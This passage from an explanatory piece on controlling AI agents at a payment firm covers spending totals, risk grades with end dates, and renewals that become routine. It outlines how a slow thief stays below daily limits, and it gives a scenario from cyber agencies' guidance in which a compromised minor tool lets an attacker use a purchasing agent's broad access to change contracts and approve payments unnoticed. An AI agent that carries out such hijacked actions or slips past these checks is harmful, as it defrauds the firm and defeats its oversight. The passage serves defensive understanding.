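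A patient attacker can stay below any such total. Stealing $4,900 a day adds up to $147,000 over 30 days. Weekly and monthly totals help, but the firm has to set them high enough to allow legitimate business, and a slow theft looks much like a busy December. Totals also miss anything the firm didn't think to count, such as two harmless-looking edits that together allow duplicate refunds.

A risk label can stay in use after the evidence for it is out of date. The cyber agencies' guidance describes an invented organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm.

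The payment firm sets end dates on its grades to prevent this. It also stores each grade with the test results it was based on.

An end date is still only a guess about how long the evidence for a grade stays valid. Model A's weights never change on the firm's machines, but attackers keep inventing new hidden instructions, so a test that A passed in March may prove little in May. Renewals can also become routine, because the head of security has a strong reason to sign when an expired grade would stop work. The firm can require a new test result with each renewal, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it.
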